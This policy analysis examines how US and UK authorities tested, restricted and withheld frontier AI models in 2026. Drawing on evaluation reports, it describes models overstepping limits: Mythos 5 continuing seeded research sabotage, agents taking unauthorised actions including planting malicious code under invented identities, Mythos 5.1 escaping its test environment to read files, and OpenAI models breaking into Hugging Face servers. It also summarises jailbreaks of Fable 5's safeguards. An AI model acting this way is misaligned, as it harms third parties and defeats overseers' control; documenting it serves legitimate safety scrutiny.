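The national security ground is the hardest to reconcile with what officials had told reporters. In their October letter the agencies wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but this ground applies only to properly classified information. On 3 August the White House official had treated the framework as unclassified, adding that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", a remark Protect Democracy quotes from Axios. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or parts of the text may be classified. The government could also have classified it later, which its rules allow in some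 circumstances.

The claim of internal deliberation is also awkward, because it protects frank discussion inside government and officials had shown this framework to the companies. The business ground is stronger. The government says that the names of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that developers supplied for national security purposes, and that publishing them would reveal developers' customers. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

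The 28 messages concern partners that the government had cleared for early access to a "covered model", so agencies had treated at least one model as covered. Agencies began clearing partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, which suggests that the practice came before the written rules. The only record that the government cited on its legal authority is the draft order from May, which includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The list does not include a separate legal analysis of the finished framework, though one may exist.

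### CAISI's public reports and its independence

CAISI used to publish some of its findings, including its joint report on o1 and its comparisons of Chinese models with American ones. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the centre for making those comparisons public and for reporting serious security flaws.

That work stopped in the same month. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the June order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) gives much the same account but takes it from another news outlet, so it is not independent confirmation.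 The Associated Press story from November is better evidence that the reports stopped.

If setting up the new system caused the pause, the reports should have resumed soon after the framework was finished in July. They had not resumed by November, and the administration has not publicly explained why. The halt also works against the administration's own aims, since the comparisons with Chinese models were a public way to demonstrate an American lead.

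Reuters, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that in April Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, to manage CAISI jointly. The White House now planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to the two men, and an official there mentioned coordination problems. The government had also dismissed the centre's director, Collin Burns, that April. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company.

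The Associated Press account of 8 November describes a looser arrangement. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts are compatible, but both rely on unnamed sources and neither cites a formal order. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

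Some critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or toned down by political appointees or out of deference to the technology industry. Others see an advantage in the move, because closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but this is weak reassurance while the reports remain unpublished, because outsiders cannot compare them with the testers' original conclusions.

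Cairncross's office holds the framework's documents and is refusing to release them. If the report about joint management is right, he also helps to run the centre that tests models under the CAISI agreements. A dispute between the two sets of testers about a model's risks might then never become public.

### What an outsider can check

For any given American model, the public record can answer only part of four basic questions.

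| Question | What outsiders can learn | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer submit the model? | Whatever the company or the government announces | Whether a company that stays silent submitted it or declined |
| What did the government test? | The broad subjects: hacking under the framework; cyber, biological and chemical risks under the CAISI agreements | The tasks, the threshold, the checkpoint and the length of the test |
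| What did it find? | Whatever the developer includes in its system card | The classified assessments, and CAISI's own account since June |
| Did the result affect the release? | The timing of a launch and any limits on who can use the model | Whether test results, business plans or political pressure caused them |

Google is an example of the first row. On 21 July it announced that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. If a company does not mention the government, it may have withheld the model, but the NSA may also have judged the model to be below the threshold, or tested it for weeks without objecting.

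System cards can fill some of these gaps, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5.5. But a developer can publish only what it knows, and under the June order the agencies share their cyber assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order's confidentiality rules mainly protect the developer's secrets from misuse by the government. Only the participants know whether the framework also restricts what a company can publish about its own test.

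The secrecy also creates a more practical problem for independent evaluators. After OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, another evaluation group, published their own investigation the same day. Protect Democracy points out that such groups cannot know whether the government's framework tests for this kind of failure. The officials' brief description leaves this unclear. A test of hacking ability would measure whether a model could carry out such a break-in, but the Hugging Face case also raised the question of whether a model would attempt one without authorisation.

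## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government intervened in two model launches within a fortnight. It ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both models three days after releasing them. It then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers, and OpenAI agreed. By Anthropic's account, British and American government testers had both examined Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so submitting the model for testing did not prevent its withdrawal.

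| Date (2026) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models | – |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls; Anthropic disables both models for everyone | – |
| 26 June | The department lets some partners use Mythos 5 again | OpenAI begins a limited preview |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | – |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available worldwide | – |
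| 8 July | – | Axios reports that the administration has cleared a broad launch |
| 9 July | – | OpenAI releases the models generally |

### What the testers found before Fable 5's launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers (automated filters) that detect risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology, and usually pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks the cyber safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software.

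Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes the UK institute's own summary of its cyber tests, which used early checkpoints of Mythos 5. The model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts, equalling Mythos Preview's best result. It reached only two of the seven milestones in Cooling Tower, the industrial exercise. The institute also ran a new exercise called Doing Life, which adds basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. No model has got past step 21 of 23. Mythos 5 reached that step more consistently than other models, though Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average.

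The institute concluded that Mythos 5, like Mythos Preview, could attack a small, weakly protected network once it was inside. The institute also gave the model a record in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging research, and Mythos 5 continued the sabotage more often than earlier models did. Anthropic did not consider this actively dangerous, because the testers had written the opening steps.

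Because the underlying model was so capable, the case for a public release rested on the safeguards, which the institute tested in their final launch version. Within a few hours, its experts had developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended the jailbreak to longer sessions, in which Fable 5 sometimes carried out several malicious steps as an agent, but they could not get it to complete long attacks reliably. The institute described these as interim results from a "compressed testing window" and warned against comparing them with its tests of other models.

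Anthropic had written that it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and they partly did. Private testers had less success than the institute, but most of them attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. About 100,000 attempts in one public competition produced two jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks.

The institute was still improving its attack when Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which opens up a wide range of harmful behaviour. OpenAI had likewise launched GPT-5.5 before the institute could confirm that the company's repairs worked.

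The US government's role in these tests is harder to establish. Anthropic names no US agency in the card's chapter on cyber risks, though it credits one favourable result to an unnamed external partner. Three days after the launch, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them in the preceding weeks. It did not name the agency or report separate US findings.

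### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often sent such letters to chip exporters about sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it disabled both models for everyone.

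Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It later traced the order to Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as routine defensive work. The company reported that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the comparison is right, the order removed a capability that anyone could still get from other models.

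The UK institute's finding looks more serious than Amazon's, at least as Anthropic describes Amazon's. The institute's testers had induced Fable 5 to take several malicious steps in a row, and Anthropic had published this on launch day. There is no public sign that the US government acted on it. On 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it had received no disclosure of a concerning narrow jailbreak "that led to a harmful result". This is hard to reconcile with the institute's report, unless Anthropic thought that older models could have taken the same steps or counted only harm to real victims.

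Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases. The treatment of GPT-5.5 supports this argument, because it remained on sale even though the UK institute had found a much broader weakness in its safeguards than the one Amazon reported.

Some observers therefore suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and the two were in court over the designation. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the libertarian R Street Institute, suggested in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that "taking down Anthropic" had become a priority for the administration. The dispute makes the suspicion reasonable. But the government lifted the order within three weeks, and during that time it also asked OpenAI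 to restrict a launch. General alarm about hacking would explain these actions at least as well as hostility to Anthropic.

The ban on foreigners would, on its face, have covered the British testers still working on Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic did not say in either statement whether their work continued. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the order as evidence that access to such models is becoming a matter for national security officials instead of open politics.

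### CAISI's retest and the return of both models

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, then trained a new classifier to block the technique. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).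 Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Mythos 5 returned at first only to a set of American organisations.

CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the centre's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI's public reports had stopped that month, so this verdict comes from Anthropic, whose product was being tested, with no account of what the testers tried or how long they had.

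Anthropic's sentence covers both the old and new safeguards. If it is accurate, testers inside the Commerce Department thought highly of the safeguards that had led their department to act. Both could be true, because strong safeguards can have a narrow gap. But this raises the question of whether CAISI tested the old version before 12 June. If it did, the department issued the order despite having results from its own experts. If not, the department forced a model off the market before asking them.

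Anthropic also made new promises to the US government. It will give designated government partners early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release. It will also assign technical staff to work with the testers and provide computing power for the tests. These promises are firmer than the testing clauses in most developers' policies, but they don't specify a number of days or let the government refuse a release. It is not publicly known whether officials demanded them in return for lifting the order.

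Anthropic also proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first two, given Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. The government had no published scale of this kind in June. One written by the companies would at least let outsiders see why officials had acted on one jailbreak and ignored another, although the companies have reason to make it hard for a jailbreak to count as serious.

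### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5. The family has three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand and that, at the government's request, it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with officials. According to the Center for American Progress, Sam Altman posted that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The Center also quotes an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July.

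It is unclear how much say officials had in choosing the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their names. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, describes them as vetted by the federal government. The records that the administration later withheld from Protect Democracy include messages to AI companies about cleared partners, the first dated 25 June, the day before the preview. These messages are consistent with government vetting of OpenAI's partners, but they could equally concern Mythos 5, whose partners the government approved on 26 June.

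The testing between those two dates is poorly documented. OpenAI wrote that outside experts, whom it did not name, would keep attacking the safeguards during the preview, and that it would study how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work. Its announcement mentions no test by CAISI or the UK institute. Showing officials what a model can do also falls short of submitting it for testing. CAISI may well have had the model, since it has an agreement with OpenAI, but the announcement doesn't confirm this.

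OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated the day of the general release, places all three models in the company's "High" category for cyber risk, below "Critical", and describes the safeguard testing as more intensive than for any earlier release. It reports over 700,000 hours of computing spent on automated attempts to find universal jailbreaks. But OpenAI had already given that figure on 26 June, so it is not evidence of extra work during the preview. These documents do not show what, if anything, the government learned in 13 days that satisfied it.

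OpenAI objected that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default". It said it had agreed to the process because this was the strongest path to a broader release within weeks. Anthropic, whose complaint was narrower, accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law, through a transparent process and on the basis of technical evidence.

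### The argument that this is licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress has made the fullest case that the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. He argued in August that no single step created this system, but that the steps together let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, the order against Anthropic serves as an implicit threat, so later requests need no legal force, and OpenAI's consent was voluntary only in form, because it had just seen what happened to a competitor. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, Conner (2026) discussed what is still unknown about the unpublished framework, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

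The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had already argued in *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) that the voluntary programme had become involuntary preapproval, citing Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Axios wrote that Lutnick had effectively created a licensing regime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of such a regime, because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

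Trump's June order disclaims any licensing requirement but leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, so K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) goes too far in calling the disclaimer an "explicit prohibition". An article on Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped him.

In its letter, the Commerce Department cited two legal grounds against Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

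Both were novel uses of the law. Earlier controls had covered only a model's weights, not the model itself. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software was not one. A bill before Congress would give the department this power, which suggests that some legislators think it doesn't already have it. And the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, so it is a strange basis for excluding a Canadian. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. Because the department withdrew the order so soon, the courts may never rule on this.

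OpenAI, by contrast, mentioned only a request and cited no legal order. Calling both interventions "licensing" therefore hides a difference between them. Anthropic faced a real licence requirement of doubtful legality, but only after its launch. OpenAI waited for approval before its general release, apparently without any legal duty to. A licensing system in the ordinary sense would require all developers to get approval before launch and would set out what they had to show. While Anthropic's models were still off the market, the law firm Paul, Weiss found no overarching federal rules.

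The power the government exercised that summer is better described as an "informal veto". The government showed that it could stop a launch, and OpenAI acted as though it believed this. Conner is right that such power can have the same effect as licensing on a company that fears it. It also lacks the protections that a licensing law would normally include, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. But two cases in one month do not establish that every developer must now wait for permission. A clear test would be whether a developer that refused a request and launched anyway suffered no consequences or was forced to withdraw the model.

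### What a developer now risks

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 after submitting it for government testing, but this does not establish that the submission led to the withdrawal. According to Anthropic, the withdrawal was prompted by a report from Amazon on a model already in public use, and the UK institute's more worrying result had led to no known action. A developer that skipped government testing would have been just as exposed to a report like Amazon's. Developers might still worry that testers' findings will reach officials, who have now shown that they will act on such findings.

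There is less evidence that a developer can lose a launch by refusing to cooperate. Anthropic says it worked with the US government on testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and OpenAI did what officials asked, so neither case shows the government punishing a developer for withholding a model from its testers. But if the Commerce Department could force Anthropic to withdraw a model even though it had cooperated, it could presumably do the same to a developer that refused.

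OpenAI's choice nevertheless looks prudent in hindsight. It gave up 13 days of general sales, while Anthropic lost 19 days and had to withdraw a model customers were already using. The comparison is rough, because no one is known to have given the government a specific jailbreak of GPT-5.6. Cooperation also mattered to Anthropic's recovery, since the company worked with officials on the new classifier and CAISI tested it. A developer that expects to need such a retest has a reason to give government testers early experience with its models, even if their approval cannot guarantee the launch.

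## The models withheld from British testers in September 2026

After the June interventions over who could use new American models, a dispute began in September over which governments could test them first. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK institute. OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra two days later, did submit its model. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. By 12 October the White House had reportedly dropped the request, and a British minister was promising that early access would continue.

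### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 1 September. Fable 5.1 went on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, described the model's cyber capabilities as the strongest of any the company had released. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of US organizations" and that it was working with the US government to add more partners, including foreign ones. The announcement did not mention the UK institute.

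The Financial Times was the first to report the decision, about a week later. People familiar with the matter told the paper that it had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, has also acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It is therefore well established that Anthropic did not submit the model, although the first reports relied on unnamed sources.

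This may not have been the first such case. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, and Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called it the institute's first exclusion from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. But Google, by its own account, shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the public could use it, and the Center for AI Safety reported in 2024 that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving the British testers early access.

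OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro, a technology news site, that the institute had tested the model before its public release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, names no government tester.

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI says that a suitably equipped Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing each step. Exceptional hacking ability alone was therefore not enough to keep an American model from the British testers.

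The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The statement did not address why the model was missing or whether the institute would get it later.

The institute had a particular reason to want to test Mythos 5.1. Weeks earlier, it had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during its cyber tests, in 10 of 122 runs. The previous model, Mythos 5, took 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. The testers had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access, so the setup differed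 from normal use.

Ticong reports that Anthropic later found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its own simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. The institute had already found misbehavior in Mythos 5, so it was well placed to check this improvement, but it did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before launch.

Testing Fable 5.1 after its release was a poor substitute for testing it beforehand. Like Fable 5, it passes some risky requests to Anthropic's Opus models, including requests for penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and for writing exploits, so a tester with an ordinary account would partly be testing Opus.

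### The request from the White House

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported the White House's request, citing a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also holds the unpublished American testing framework. On 25 September a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

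The senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models first to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official explained that "they're American companies" and called the practice "our policy with every new frontier model".

This reason makes some sense before a launch, when a model might expose flaws that American defenders have not yet fixed. It makes less sense once the model is on public sale, because keeping it from an allied government's testers then protects little, unless they would get a version with fewer safeguards.

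Neither developer explained its position. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The companies and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters. There is good evidence for the request, from an American official and a British one, but neither company has confirmed on the record that it complied.

Press accounts also differ on how much the White House asked for. Politico reported that it asked companies to wait until an American review was finished. The Telegraph, in its October account of the reversal, reported that it asked them not to share models with the institute at all before release. If American officials received a model 30 days before launch and finished their review in ten, British testers could still have had it for 20 days under the request Politico described. If the review took all 30 days, the two requests would have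 had the same effect.

The companies may not have withheld the three models launched the week of Politico's report, although the timing suggested that they had. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says in its subheading that Anthropic had refused for the second time within a month, but it cites only the reported request. OpenAI or Anthropic could have given the institute a model before receiving that request, or American officials could have finished their review in time for a British test.

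| Model | Release (2026) | Did the UK institute have it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | The Financial Times' report, and the institute director's acknowledgement |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | The Cabinet Office's statement |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Not established | The reported request does not show whether Anthropic withheld it |
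| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Not established | The reported request does not show whether OpenAI withheld them |

### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

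The next day, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said on the record that the country had worked closely with the United States to keep its access, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while he credited a recent AI summit involving King Charles that had brought ministers and technology executives together.

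Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but he would not promise that the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution was reasonable, because the White House had made and dropped its request within weeks and could make another just as easily.

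Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a British think tank, had been much blunter in September, calling the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". He also dismissed as "unserious" any British AI strategy that relied on the government's testing institute for more than another two years. The reversal counts against his first remark, but Britain still depends on American decisions, which was the problem behind both remarks.

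The announcement also left unclear whether Britain will again receive models at the same time as the American testers, or only after they finish but still some time before launch. Narayan's promise is compatible with either, though the second could leave the institute with only a few days.

It is harder to establish whether the institute has tested particular models released since, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Narayan spoke about access in general, and *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the restricted version of Fable 5.2, does not mention British testing. It refers readers to the system card for detailed safety results. The page describes customers as "vetted organizations", without the earlier limit to American ones. This may mean that more foreign customers have access, but it does not show whether the institute has tested the model.

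On 12 October the AI Security Institute's home page featured a comparison of open and closed models, a study of persuasion and the institute's partnership with Google DeepMind, but no test of a model released in September. This is only weak evidence that no such test took place, because the home page shows selected work and the institute often publishes results long after a test, if at all.

These sources do not confirm whether Britain had access to Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A system card naming the institute as a pre-release tester would confirm access to that model. A company's failure to mention the institute would not rule out access, since OpenAI left the institute out of its launch-day safety overview for Astra even though the institute had tested the model.

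### Three explanations for the missing submissions

Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 for its own reasons, in response to a government request, or because it was unable to share the model abroad. These explanations overlap because a company chooses whether to comply with a request that has no legal force, and any limits on foreign access may have come from the government.

The best evidence that Anthropic had a choice is Astra, a model with remarkable hacking abilities that another American company submitted in the same week that Anthropic withheld its own. Anthropic also had a recent reason to be wary of outside cyber tests. After the unauthorised actions that the institute reported in August, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. Ticong does not say whether the pause covered the institute's work or was still in force on 1 September.

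Even if it was, the pause would not explain why the institute had no access for other tests, such as those on biology. Anthropic was also still working with outsiders. It commissioned two organisations to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Anthropic reports in the system card that an unnamed partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment.

Some claims about Anthropic's motives came from people who may not have known them. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a protectionist turn among American AI companies, and saw Anthropic as falling into line with the Trump administration. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed British regulation of online speech, but the official who spoke to Politico gave a different reason. Anthropic mentioned only its coordination with the US government on wider access. When The Next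 Web covered the story on 10 September, the company had not publicly explained why it left out the institute.

The evidence for a government request is more direct. An American official described and defended it, a British official confirmed the report, and Narayan later said he had worked with Washington to keep British access. Politico also reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far, citing Mythos 5.1.

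The main gap in this explanation is the date of the request. Politico reported the request more than three weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. If the White House first asked in mid-September, Anthropic could not have been complying with that request on 1 September, though officials might have applied pressure earlier. If the request dates from August, it is unclear why OpenAI submitted Astra. One possible reason, suggested by the official's claim that the policy applied to "every new frontier model", is that American officials had finished reviewing Astra before OpenAI gave it to Britain, but no public source confirms this.

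The third explanation fits Anthropic's own words best, because Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. The US government had reportedly been deciding who could use such models since the summer. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, needed government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also lacked Mythos 5.1, though it began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks.

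Limits on customers do not necessarily apply to testers, however. Ticong points out that the institute tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had limited the model to selected American organisations after a government review. The objection is fair, but the institute ran its pre-launch tests before the June export controls, and Ticong gives no date for the runs reported in August. Neither set of tests therefore shows clearly what Washington allowed after imposing the controls.

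A stronger objection is that Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale. A rule limiting Mythos 5.1 to American organisations would not obviously have stopped the company from letting the institute test Fable 5.1's safeguards before launch, as it had with Fable 5. The reports about Mythos 5.1 do not address whether it did. Limits on foreign customers would also do little to explain a hold on Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, since Kelly's account of their launch mentions no such limits.

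Several records could separate these explanations:

- A dated copy of the request would show whether it came before 1 September and whether it covered Mythos 5.1.
- Correspondence between Anthropic and the institute would show whether the company had planned a test and cancelled it, or had never offered one.
- The dates of the American and British tests of Astra would show whether OpenAI had waited for Washington.
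- Evidence that another foreign government had received Mythos 5.1 before release would largely rule out a general limit on foreign access.

The government is withholding some records that might help. Its list of them in the Protect Democracy case includes messages to AI companies about approved partners, sent between 25 June and 17 September. Mythos 5.1 was released in that period. The testing framework may also contain a rule on foreign governments, a question Conner raised in Lawfare.

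Government pressure is the most likely explanation, because it would account for both Anthropic's wording and the later request. The case is weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for the models launched after the request, since nobody has shown that officials had asked Anthropic to withhold it from British testers by the time it was released. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that Anthropic turned against British testing of its own accord.

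### Whether the companies broke a written commitment

No known written commitment required Anthropic to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute. Neither the Bletchley statement nor the Seoul commitments entitled Britain to any particular model. The Seoul text makes the institute's role with American companies depend on the US government's approval, so waiting at Washington's request would have been consistent with that text.

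In January 2025 the British government was still negotiating with developers over access before deployment. Any private agreement that followed might set firmer terms, and could include deadlines or exceptions that outsiders have not seen. Neither the Cabinet Office nor the institute's director is known to have accused Anthropic of breaking such an agreement. Stan describes the tests as voluntary.

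Anthropic is more open to criticism for its silence. Its launch announcement described outside testing in general terms and did not mention that a regular government tester had not taken part, which readers learned from a newspaper. British parliamentarians made much the same complaint about Google in 2025, citing the Seoul promise to explain any government role in testing. Anthropic's silence is as hard to call a breach of that promise as Google's was.

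Some critics worried more about the consequences than about any promise. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that the UK institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. British officials feared that the US government would become the only one reviewing frontier models, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). In that case, much of the testing could fall to CAISI, whose public reports on models had stopped in June.

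Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could have given the institute a legal right to test Mythos 5.1. But if Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, the company would have faced conflicting demands from two governments, one of which had forced it to withdraw its products three months earlier.

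## How many models have been submitted

Neither the British nor the American government publishes a list of the models developers have submitted. Each government's testing institute has given a total for its testing, but neither total counts submissions. The disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mythos 5.1 each concerned a single model, so without a count of submissions they do not show whether a missing one is unusual.

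### The official totals

The British figure dates from December 2025, when the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described "extensive research on more than 30 frontier systems" over two years. A companion post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, refers to evaluations of over 30 models and adds that the institute had mostly shared its results inside government and with companies. Neither text says how many models the institute had access to before release.

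The institute cannot have received every model in its Trends Report before release. The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, but the institute opened in November 2023, so any earlier models were already public when it began testing. The total may also include open-source models, which developers don't need to submit. The institute did not list the models because it wanted to describe trends rather than compare developers, so outsiders cannot tell which ones were submitted.

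The UK government's press release on the same findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gives no breakdown either. In it, Narayan, the AI minister, describes working with developers to fix weaknesses in leading systems "before they are widely used", a description that could also fit a fix made a month after launch.

The American figure is more recent, from 5 May 2026, when NIST announced that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations". The preceding sentence of the announcement mentions evaluations before release, assessments after release and other research, so the total may include all three. It also counts evaluations rather than models, so it could include Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice, because the American institute tested that model before its release in 2024 and again as a comparison for o1. Some of the evaluations were of models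 that were still unreleased in May 2026, and a few of those may never be released.

Adding the two figures would count o1 and GPT-5 twice, because both institutes tested them. Dividing the figures by the number of models on the market would not give the share tested before release, because the totals include tests of public models and do not name the unreleased ones.

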